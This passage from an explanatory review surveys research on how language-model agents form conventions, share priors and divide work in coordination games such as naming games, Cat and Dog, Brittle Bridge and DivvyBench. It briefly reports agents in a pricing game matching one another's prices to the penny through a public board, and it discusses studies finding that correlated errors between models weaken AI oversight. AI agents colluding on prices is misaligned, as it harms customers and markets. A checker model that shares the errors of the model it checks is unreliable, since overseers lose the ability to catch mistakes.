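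Nobody told these agents that a group existed, so they can't have had common knowledge of any practice. Their habit may therefore not count as a convention under the strict definition, which requires common knowledge. It still coordinated them as a convention would, which supports the critics of that requirement.

The agents also responded to precedents consistently. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents that had succeeded in their first interaction repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. Switching after a failure works well with a new partner, but two agents that kept meeting each other would swap letters and still not match. The published probabilities imply that they would fail again about 95% of the time, then match about half the time in the following round, when their choices would be less predictable.

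Which letter won depended partly on how agents reacted to earlier failures. Llama 3.1 agents showed no clear preference in their first interaction, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By the third, they chose it 56.3% of the time because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After failing with M and then Q, agents chose M next 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Further interactions magnified this difference and pushed groups towards M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and tests of a single agent with no history would miss it.

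Interaction can even reverse what individual agents prefer. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents choose between pairs of words such as "straight" and "gay". A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Every group that reached agreement chose the same word once it was above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words. A trial with a few agents may therefore be a poor guide to what a large group will settle on.

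Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. In experiments with people, this has taken a committed minority of about 25% of the group. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the group had settled on the letter that the model's groups tended to favour. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any pressure, so a long record of success doesn't guarantee that agents will stick to a practice.

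### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions were spontaneous. They object in part to a rule in the simulation code, taken from the standard naming game, that narrows an agent's vocabulary to the matched word after each success. This makes later matches on that word more likely.

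Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the models' training data may have included such games. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge, though many did. An agent reproducing what it learned in training would look the same from outside as one forming a convention.

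In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the narrowing rule as a standard part of the naming game. The rule acts on one pair at a time, so it doesn't explain how pairs that agreed on different letters all end up with the same one. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one partner or a whole population, and the models always answered one partner. An agent that believed this and stuck to its first success would keep the group from agreeing. They add that knowing the game doesn't let an agent predict which letter will win, and that agents following a script would have ignored the committed minorities.

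The argument about minorities is weaker because training could explain both why groups agree and why a minority can tip them. A model could have learned a rule in training, such as "use whatever has worked lately", and agents that followed it would also give way to a determined minority. Training doesn't so easily explain the collective bias, since a rule like that would treat Q and M alike.

For dividing up work, it hardly matters whether an agent invented a habit or read about it, as long as its partners share the habit. The distinction matters more to researchers who want to use groups of agents as models of human society. But people are also influenced by what they have read. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

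### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In those experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a fixed set of neighbours instead. They simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the probabilities of four models' responses to each possible memory.

Agents with fewer neighbours took longer to agree for three of the models, but not for Llama. Agents based on the QwQ model took up to twelve times as long with four neighbours each as in a group where everyone could meet, and never more than 1.8 times as long with 16 neighbours. For two pairs of words, GPT-4o groups in which each agent had four neighbours usually settled on the opposite word from groups in which everyone could meet.

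Position also mattered for committed minorities. In the network with the most uneven connections, a minority had to make up a median of 3% of the group to overturn a convention if it held the best-connected positions, 16% if its positions were random, and 35% if it held the least-connected ones. An agent that deals with many others, such as one that reviews everybody's work, could therefore change a group's habits far more easily than one that deals with few.

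In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) also varied memory. They ran 432 simulations of 16 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with three neighbours and a memory of 2, 5 or 10 interactions. In decentralised networks, where short paths connect the agents, groups settled more slowly when memory was longer. In centralised networks, which have tighter clusters and longer paths, longer memory helped groups settle faster, but they settled on several competing letters instead of one.

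The agents' choices fitted a simple rule of expecting partners to do what they had most often done before and responding to that. This helps explain why long memories can hinder coordination, since old interactions still count after local habits have changed. Agents that linked different parts of a network also did worse than those in tight clusters, presumably because a precedent from one neighbour was wrong for another.

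These are all matching problems. An agent that has learned "M works" can use M with everyone in a group that agrees on it, but an agent that has learned "coding works" can use that only with a partner that tests. If partners keep changing and look alike, half of all pairs will still fail, as in O'Connor's population without colours. Copying the partner after a failure doesn't help either, because both agents made the same choice. The habit of repeating a successful split with the same partner should carry over.

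### Eighteen agents and three kinds of work

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a division of labour. They simulated 18 agents, with two families of six and six unrelated agents. Each agent needed three resources, and its benefit depended on whichever it was shortest of. In each of 30 rounds, the agents formed communities, made speeches and suggested how they and others might spend their time. Each agent then divided its labour among the resources, and the community pooled the output and shared it out. Nobody assigned roles, but agents could propose them to one another.

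Ji and colleagues measured specialisation with a lock-in score whose maximum is 1. The score levelled off at 0.972 when all agents began with equal skills, and at 0.985 when each group began with an advantage in a different resource. They conclude that a stable division of labour emerged without central coordination.

The score can't support that conclusion. Ji and colleagues define it in one place as the similarity between an agent's skills and its preferences, and in another as the similarity between its skills and its labour. Neither version compares one agent with another. An agent's skill at a task also grows by the amount of labour it puts in, so the skills of any agent with steady habits come to resemble its labour. If the score compares skills with labour, three imaginary groups that start with equal skills would get these scores after 30 rounds:

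| What the 18 agents do | Lock-in score | Have they divided the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents work on each resource | 0.996 | Yes |
| All 18 work on the same resource | 0.996 | No |
| All 18 spread their time evenly over the three resources | 1.000 | No |

The version based on preferences has the same flaw. If each agent works mainly on what it wants to consume, its skills will come to match its preferences whatever the others do.

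The higher score for complementary skills is also unsurprising, because an agent that devotes itself to one resource starts with a score of 0.58 if its skills are equal, but 0.94 if it is already four times as good at that resource as at the others. When Ji and colleagues removed the modules that gave agents emotions, moral judgments and a sense of social identity, agents with equal skills scored 0.979, compared with 0.971 in the full version. They infer that the language model itself largely produces the specialisation, but the formula alone could produce scores this high.

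A better test would compare each agent's labour with the others' and check that the group kept producing all three resources. The mechanism is plausible enough. An agent that improves at a job by doing it has a growing reason to keep it, so precedent comes to affect payoffs as well as expectations.

### When a poor division sticks

When agents have a growing reason to keep their jobs, they can also get stuck with a bad initial split. In the earlier example where A is the better programmer, the team scores 1 if A codes and B tests, and 0.6 if they do the reverse. Agents that toss coins and keep the first split they find end up with the worse one half the time. That split can still meet all of Lewis's conditions for a convention.

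The team can swap roles with only a small loss. If A moves to the code and B responds by moving to the tests one round later, the team loses 0.6 once and gains 0.4 in every round after that, which makes up the loss within two rounds. But B has to recognise that A is trying to swap roles. If B takes the move for a mistake and stays where it is until A gives up, the team loses points and gains nothing. If B moves just as A goes back, they collide again.

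Two agents can avoid getting stuck with the worse division of roles by trying both. After their first successful split, they swap jobs once, compare the two scores and keep the better division. Over ten rounds, counting from that first split, they earn 9.6 points, compared with an average of 8 for agents that keep the first division they find. Both agents have to follow this procedure and see the scores, and they should swap early, before practice makes the first division look better than it is.

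A trial swap won't help when the roles have different payoffs. O'Connor's blue coders would get a lower payoff as testers, so they have no reason to agree to a swap. Being willing to abandon old habits doesn't guarantee better ones either. The Llama 3.1 groups that dropped their letter had been matching every time, and the new letter gave them no higher payoff than the old one.

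## Shared priors: when being the same model helps and when it hurts

Agents that have never met have no precedents to follow, but copies of one model have the same training. "Shared priors" can refer to any of three things they might have in common.

Two copies about to play the two-job game may share a belief about the world, such as that the code will take longer than the tests. They may also find the same job salient, so that both think of the code first, and they may share a tendency to act, such as each choosing the code nine times out of ten.

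| What the agents share | In a matching problem | In a splitting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | Helps, because both work out the same best option | Helps, because both work out the same best division of labour |
| A sense of what is salient | Helps when several options are equally good | Helps if a whole assignment stands out, hurts if one job does |
| A tendency to act | Needed, and it has to favour one option strongly | Causes collisions, unless the agents see different things |

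Agents can share one of these without the others. Two agents that both think of the code first will still split the work if they follow the rule "agent 1 takes the job that comes to mind first". Two agents may both write the code for different reasons, one because it looks harder and the other because the prompt lists it first.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 named theirs "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random would have the same branch name at least 35% of the time (18 × 17 out of 30 × 29). The agents could have chosen any name, so this rate would be impressive if they had been trying to match, but branches are meant to keep the agents' work separate.

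Agents in another group were told to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Because the prompt didn't ask for variety, the overlap in projects is better evidence of a strong shared tendency than of a failed attempt to divide the work.

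The job queue is closer to a true splitting problem, because the agents had to share a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other means of coordinating, and soon set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Being the same model may not fully explain this. When everyone else floods a queue, an agent that asks less often gets less access, so agents with little in common might have flooded it too.

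Being the same model can also help agents match each other when others don't want them to. In a pricing game, Anthropic's agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny, even when they had no way to message each other.

Anthropic expects agents outside the lab to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would, though it didn't run any of these tests on people.

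### How alike different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each language model to each of 100 open-ended requests. It compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

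These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what score is normal. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Some of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. But the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. Neither study collected answers from people for comparison.

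For coordination, counting ideas is more useful. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, so two of these answers picked at random would both make that comparison about 72% of the time. But time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

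Models also tend to share mistaken beliefs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since accurate models often agree because both are right. On one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

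Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions will agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. Among 130 models, the more capable a model was, the more similar it was to models of about the same ability from other developers. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so they are better evidence of shared beliefs than of a tendency to pick the same job.

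Shared mistakes matter even after agents have divided the work. If A writes the code and B writes the tests, but they misread the specification in the same way, the faulty code will pass the tests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors in models that judge which of two answers is better. On one standard test, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between Gemini models (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one.

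Suppose each of two judges is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.07 between their errors raises this to 1.6%, and one of 0.42 raises it to 4.8%. A checker from a different class of model may therefore catch more mistakes, although it may also make more of its own.

Adding more models doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that for 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

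### The Cat and Dog game

If copies of a model think alike, they might be able to use that to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues tested this with nine small games as part of a study of zero-shot coordination, in which independently built agents have to work together without earlier contact. Some agents chose each move during play, while others wrote a program for both players in advance.

In Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice can bail out, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or signal to Bob for free by turning on a light on his side or leaving it off. Bob can then bail out or guess the animal.

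| What happens | Joint score |
|---|---|
| Alice bails out | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice signals and Bob understands her | 10 |
| Alice signals and Bob reads the signal the opposite way | −10 |
| Alice signals and Bob bails out | 0.5 |

If Bob guesses what the light means and is right with probability q, signalling earns an average of 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10. This is better than removing the wall only if q is above 3/4. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so with an unknown partner q may be only 1/2. Signalling would then earn 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

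The game already assigns the roles of Alice and Bob, so the players only need to use the same code. Thinking alike should help with a matching problem like this.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used one code, "on means cat", and coordinated well with itself. But in one game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, Bob took a light turned on deliberately as a warning and guessed dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the safe choice, removing the wall as Alice and bailing out as Bob when they saw only a signal.

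The programs show how quickly coordination collapses when the partner changes:

| Model that wrote the program | One program plays both parts | Two programs written separately by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
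| **Average** | **9.8** | **2.4** | **−0.5** |

Every model could write a program that coordinated with a copy of itself, but only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reliably wrote compatible programs on separate occasions. No model's programs coordinated well with those of other models. The middle column is based on three pairs per model, so a single clash has a large effect.

### Telling an agent that its partner is a copy

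Hayler and colleagues then told the agents that choose move by move that the other player was an identical instance of the same model. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information about the animal, so if he guesses, the expected score is 0 instead of the safe 5. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also became less cautious. When the animal was a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from more than 95%.

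Taking more risks with a copy can be reasonable, but only if the model has a very consistent code. Suppose an agent uses "on means cat" with probability p in either role, and the opposite code otherwise. Two copies then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This exceeds 3/4 only if the agent uses the same code more than about 85% of the time.

A second problem is that Alice and Bob see different prompts. Alice has to decide how to signal a cat, while Bob has to decide what a light means. The same model may turn the light on for a cat when it plays Alice, but take the light to mean a dog when it plays Bob.

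An agent could avoid this by working out a complete code for both players before acting in either role. Writing a program for both players forces a model to do that, which may be why GPT-5.2's separately written programs agreed so well. But it wasn't enough for Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2, whose separately written programs often used different codes.

### More capable models and more reasoning

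Newer models don't consistently do better. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall as Alice when they weren't told that their partner was a copy:

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot and GPT-5.6 Sol very little. It seemed to hurt the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made small models more likely to hallucinate a convention that their partner didn't share. In a separate test, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice.

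A low figure in the table reflects a mistake if the partner is unknown, but not necessarily if the partner is a copy. If GPT-5.6 Sol always uses the same code in both roles, two copies would score 10 by signalling. The table shows only how often Alice signals, not whether a copy would understand her.

Even a consistent rule can depend on the language of the prompt. Many of the programs paired animals with signals in alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent prompted in English and one prompted in German could apply the same rule to the same game and end up with opposite codes.

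### Training agents to avoid private codes

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, encountered this problem before language model researchers did. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues developed two influential responses, other-play in 2020 and off-belief learning in 2021.

Other-play trains an agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable parts of the game may have swapped names. In Cat and Dog, one player's "on" might be the other's "off". Any signal based on those names then fails half the time and scores 0 on average, so the agent learns to remove the wall. But the method can't solve the two-job game, because if one agent's "code" may be the other's "tests", every plan succeeds exactly half the time.

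Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A light switched at random gives Bob no information about the animal, so he learns to bail out when he sees only the light, and Alice learns to remove the wall. This produces a level-1 agent. A level-2 agent learns to interpret moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. Repeating this process at higher levels lets conventions develop from a common starting point.

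*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured how much such agents rely on conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The researchers used the hints and visible cards to calculate how likely each play was to fail if hints had only their literal meaning. They subtracted the actual failure rate from this expected rate to get what they call the convention gap.

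The gap was 1.57 percentage points for level-1 agents, 21.68 for level-5 agents and 26.16 for people. The level-5 agents outscored the people, averaging 24.2 points to 18.5, so the gap doesn't measure skill. Conventions aren't its only cause, because a partner who simply gives hints about playable cards also creates a gap.

People and agents differed most when a hint about one card led a player to play another. In one such situation, 69.6% of people's plays would have been expected to fail based on literal information, but only 5.7% did. These people belonged to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so their shared priors came from learning the same written system as well as from what they would have found natural anyway.

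### Writing the principles down

Hayler and colleagues' coordination-friendly definition gives language models a shared text of this kind, but it states general principles instead of particular conventions. They assume that independent developers could agree to put the same statement in their agents' prompts. Their hand-written version is the second-level instruction mentioned earlier, which warns against arbitrary conventions. The prompts without it already went slightly beyond the first level, because they told agents to aim for good results with independently produced partners.

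The definition worked very well in Cat and Dog. Every game with the definition earned 5, across all 16 pairings of four models, including each model with itself. Without it, the pairings averaged from −1 to 7. Worked examples from three other games were much less reliable than the definition. Among agents choosing move by move, the definition reduced serious coordination failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

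Playing safe lowered scores in a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, where partners had time to learn each other's code. Grok's average score fell from 95.8 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50, because both took the safe option in every round. Grok lost nearly half its score to avoid serious failures that had affected only 4% of its games.

The definition had mixed effects in Brittle Bridge, a splitting problem in which two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. The score drops by 1,000 points for a collapse and by 1 point for each turn. With the definition, Grok's average score improved from −150 to −16, but its rate of serious failures rose from 14% to 30%. The agents avoided collapses by waiting, but sometimes each waited for the other to go first.

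Hayler and colleagues also had a program search for a better definition by repeatedly revising the wording and testing the results. The winning version tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations their partner might have. It is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one and worked better when Grok chose its actions move by move. It also brought modest gains when programs written by different models had to work together, but none when the same model had written the programs separately.

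### Agreeing on who goes first

Copies of the same model can arrive at the same rule for splitting roles, but to apply it they need a difference between them that being copies doesn't provide. In Brittle Bridge, the programs could use the players' numbers, and one program written by Grok 4.1 Fast always sent player 0 across first. Grok's separately written programs averaged −9 with one another, the best result of any model, but −173 with programs by other models.

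In another game, two agents have to pass each other in a tunnel that is too narrow in the middle for both. A program by Claude Opus 4.5 made the agent heading right wait, while one by GPT-5.2 gave that agent priority. Both rules are sensible, but if Claude's agent is heading right and GPT's is heading left, both wait. If they swap places, both try to go first.

One of GPT-5.2's programs solved Brittle Bridge differently. When both agents step onto the bridge together, they retreat and wait for random lengths of time until one enters alone. GPT-5.2's programs averaged −13 when paired with each other, a little slower than Grok's, and −24 when paired with other models' programs, where they were much safer than Grok's.

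## Labels and task structure: reading one's part from the situation

Grok's rule that player 0 crosses the bridge first works because it ties a number to an action. Without the rule, both players could know who was player 0 and still step onto the bridge together. Agents can use a difference between them to divide their work only if they all see the difference, agree on what the task requires, and follow a rule that connects the two.

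### A title is not a job

The titles "Leader" and "Follower" distinguish two agents but don't settle who takes which ball. In a kitchen, "Chef" and "Assistant" also suggest who bakes and who chops, but they would be little help in dividing up coloured balls.

Agents must also agree on what each target needs. A target is anything they have to collect, search or finish. Some targets need exactly one agent, some need several at once, and some need one agent after another, as when one cook has to cut a pepper before another can bake it. If A thinks a crate needs one agent and B thinks it needs two, B may stand beside it waiting for help while A works elsewhere, even if both know which of them is the Leader.

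Yuan and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes agents consider both matters before they act. They call it Theory of Scene, in contrast to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and will do. The agent first describes the situation. It then decides whether the labels and the scene have already divided the work, or whether everyone faces the same targets. If nothing has divided the work yet, it sorts the targets by what they need and applies a rule to each kind:

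| What the target needs | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| All agents together | All take the first such target in a shared order |
| Exactly one agent | Each takes the share of the list that goes with its label |
| One agent after another | Each works on the stage that goes with its label |

The procedure and the labels both proved necessary. In one test, two agents at a temperature of zero had to divide eight targets between them. This is how often they finished in time:

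| | Identical descriptions | "Leader" and "Follower" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| Theory of Scene | 0.7% | 100% |

Calling the agents A0 and A1 instead gave 92.7%. Both pairs of labels distinguish the agents equally well, but "Leader" also suggests who takes the first item. When the agents had to take every target together, Theory of Scene succeeded every time, even with identical descriptions.

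### Eight targets in ten steps

These figures come from DivvyBench, the ball-clearing test introduced earlier. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, and they succeed only if they take all eight. In other versions, the targets are areas for drones to survey or places to search in a flat.

If every target needs only one agent, a perfect pair finishes in four steps, with six to spare. One agent could take all eight of these targets in eight steps, so a pair that fails this version has done worse than one agent could have done alone. The minimum is eight steps if every target needs both agents, and six if four targets need one agent and four need both.

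The main experiments used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with its extended thinking switched off. The prompt told both agents that they reasoned in the same way and that only their labels distinguished them. Each figure below covers 150 games:

| Method | Splitting | Matching | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the scene alone | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Choose what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
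| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Predict the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Agents that considered only the scene tended to choose the same obvious target, which is what matching requires. Predicting what their partner would do helped agents choose different targets but made matching less reliable. These predictions were far more accurate in the matching games, where agents could manage without them.

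The near-perfect splitting score for Theory of Scene is partly due to the generous limit. On average, those agents took nothing on 15.4% of their steps, compared with 48.7% for agents acting on the scene alone.

### One game, step by step

One of the mixed games had eight balls on a table. The red, blue, green and yellow balls were heavy and needed both agents, while the orange, purple, pink and brown ones were light and needed exactly one.

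On the first step, each agent noted that neither of them owned any of the balls. Each then sorted the balls into heavy and light and applied the rule for heavy ones, which was to choose the first on the list. Both therefore chose red and lifted it together. By the fifth step all four heavy balls were gone, so the pair hadn't wasted a move. The Leader then took orange and the Follower took purple. That left pink and brown, which they could take in a sixth step to finish in the minimum number of steps.

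The prompt doesn't specify how to divide the list of light balls between the Leader and the Follower. The Leader might take every other ball or the first half of the list. Either way, the Leader starts with orange and the Follower starts with purple or pink, so the agents don't collide on the first step even if they divide the list differently, provided both think the Leader comes first.

### Is the work still unassigned?

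Theory of Scene nearly gives the agents the answer. Its prompt tells each agent to "take your share by role over that order" and adds that the others will take the rest. The rules of the game already state which balls need one agent and which need two, so the agents have little to work out beyond the order of the list and which label comes first.

Yuan and colleagues' own tests support this objection. When they removed the step that sorts the targets, along with its rules, success fell to 83.3% on splitting, 76.0% on matching and 18.0% on mixed games. Removing the step about who owns what made almost no difference. So on DivvyBench, most of the benefit comes from the part of the prompt with the explicit instructions.

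This is a procedure, the third of the four levels. The methods it beat gave agents only a general way of thinking, so the comparison is partly between more instruction and less, but extra instruction doesn't account for the whole difference. When the researchers added the same two steps to the prompt for predicting the partner, the agents still acted on their guesses about each other. Splitting improved from 72.7% to 88.7%, but matching fell from 86.7% to 68.7%.

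These results show that agents given one general procedure can use a bare label to divide many kinds of work, but not that they would arrive at the procedure unprompted. A developer who puts it in every prompt has already chosen the rule that the agents will share, though the developer doesn't need to know the tasks in advance. Stronger models may need less help. GPT-5.6 Luna did well on Sinishaw and colleagues' splitting problems without any such procedure, possibly by using its player number.

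### When agents don't see or reason alike

A rule about the first item on a list works only if both agents see the list in the same order. When the two agents saw the targets in opposite orders, Theory of Scene still succeeded in 99.3% of splitting games and 93.3% of matching games, but in only 83.3% of mixed ones. Agents that saw the same order usually followed it, while those that saw different orders often sorted the names alphabetically, which each could do alone. Alphabetical sorting would not work for agents prompted in different languages, as the Cat and Dog game showed.

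The agents didn't need to be copies of the same model either. With Gemma-4-26B or the smaller Qwen3.5-9B as the partner, success stayed at 96.7% or higher in every setting. When only one agent used Theory of Scene and the other acted on the scene alone, pairs still finished at least 94% of games in each setting, although 36% of their steps in the splitting games took nothing. An agent can therefore work with a partner that doesn't know the procedure if there is time to recover from collisions.

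Theory of Scene also stayed close to perfect in groups of up to five. Most other methods got worse at matching as groups grew, because every agent has to make the right choice in the same step. If each agent picks the shared target 95% of the time, a group of two succeeds on 90% of steps and a group of five on only 77%.

### Sharing a lake and sharing a kitchen

GovSim tests whether agents can share a resource that can run out. In Yuan and colleagues' version, five agents privately decide how much to take from a pool of 100 units, such as fish in a lake. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. The group can therefore take 50 units a round, or 10 each, without shrinking the pool.

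With Theory of Scene, the pool of fish lasted for 85% of the twelve rounds on average, compared with 27% when agents acted on the scene alone and 32% when they predicted one another. Agents that expected the others to take a lot had a reason to take fish before the others did.

When five agents each take 10 units, they all do the same thing and don't need labels to tell them apart. With 100 agents, the fair share is half a unit, but an agent can take only whole units. Half of them must therefore take one unit and the rest nothing, so the agents have to settle which of them take a unit.

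In longer games set on a shared pasture, half the runs with Theory of Scene had collapsed by round 12. The agents usually divided half the pool among themselves, but dividing all of it in a single round ended the game.

In Overcooked, two agents share a kitchen and deliver as many dishes as they can in 50 steps. The agents were labeled Chef and Assistant, and in the printed example each had its own equipment. The Assistant fetched a pepper and put it on the chopping board, while the Chef fetched a dish and waited for something to cook. Pairs using Theory of Scene delivered 3.67 dishes on average, compared with 3.09 for pairs that predicted each other and 2.41 for pairs that acted on the scene alone.

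Adding the two steps from Theory of Scene to the prediction prompt closed almost all of the gap in this game. When labels already divide the work, agents have much less to settle, and they are less likely to go wrong by guessing what their partner will do.

### Students who had to add up to a number

People can also develop roles when nobody has a label. Roberts and Goldstone (2011) studied this in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* with 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17. A computer picked a number from 51 to 100, and in each round every student entered a number from 0 to 50 without talking. The students then saw whether their total was too high or too low and, in alternate games, by how much. A game ended when the total matched the computer's number or after 15 rounds. Riedl later gave this game to language models.

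Suppose ten players each enter a number and need a total of 73. The total is 70 if they all enter 7 and 80 if they all enter 8. To reach 73, three have to enter 8 and the other seven 7. If they all respond to the feedback in the same way, their total will jump between 70 and 80 forever. If each tossed a coin to choose between 7 and 8, they would hit 73 about 12% of the time.

Larger groups took longer to find the number:

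| Group size | Average rounds, told only "too high" or "too low" | Average rounds, told by how much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 to 7 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 or more | 12.0 | 11.1 |

In the large groups, each student's adjustments became steadier as a game went on, and fewer students changed their number. Games finished sooner when members differed more in how strongly they reacted. Members of small groups instead became more alike from game to game. Seventeen people adjusting together overshoot by much more than two people do.

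Many students in large groups said afterwards that they had stopped adjusting near the target because they expected someone else to do it. This helps only if some students keep adjusting, because otherwise the total won't move. In each large group, at least one student also tried to cancel out an expected overreaction by moving in the opposite direction, which slowed the group down.

Roberts and Goldstone tested only four large groups, and the increase in differences between their members over successive games was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068). Their simulations suggest a simple way such roles could arise. Each simulated player drew the size of its first adjustment at random, kept to it, and reduced it only when the feedback changed direction. These groups needed 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for the students. Groups whose players drew a new adjustment every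 round needed 13.6, so persistent differences can help even if nobody planned them.

### The same game with language models

Riedl ran 600 games with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 under each of three prompts. The agents didn't know the size of their group. Besides the rules, even the plain prompt told every agent to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. This pushes identical agents towards identical guesses. If every agent follows the instruction exactly, the group can usually reach the target only if the target is a multiple of the number of agents.

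The second prompt added a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the persona and told agents to think about the others, consider what roles they were playing, and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". This wording describes the behaviour the experiment was designed to detect.

Among other tests for roles, Riedl used a statistical model to check whether particular agents consistently guessed higher or lower than others, or adjusted at different rates. Groups with personas showed more of these stable differences, and groups with the third prompt showed even more. It didn't matter which personas a group had or how varied they were. But each agent saw only its own persona, so a persona could make it behave differently without specifying how it should differ from the rest.

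To test whether the differences fitted together, Riedl measured synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses give only in combination. Similarly, you have to see both of two coins to know whether they match. By the main test, synergy was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas, and only 18% with the third prompt.

The results were more favourable on another measure, which tested how well the guesses of three agents predicted the whole group's next error. The predictions were no better than chance for the first two prompts but clearly better for the third, which Riedl takes as evidence of coordination directed at the goal. However, adding a third agent barely improved on the prediction from the best pair, and a group can also be predictable simply because its agents move together. A stricter version of the synergy test, which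 allowed for what independent binary search would produce, showed an effect only with the third prompt (p = 0.025). The evidence for complementary roles is therefore suggestive, but it depends a good deal on the measure.

The success rate of GPT-4.1 groups didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Four other models, with about 100 games per prompt, gave these results:

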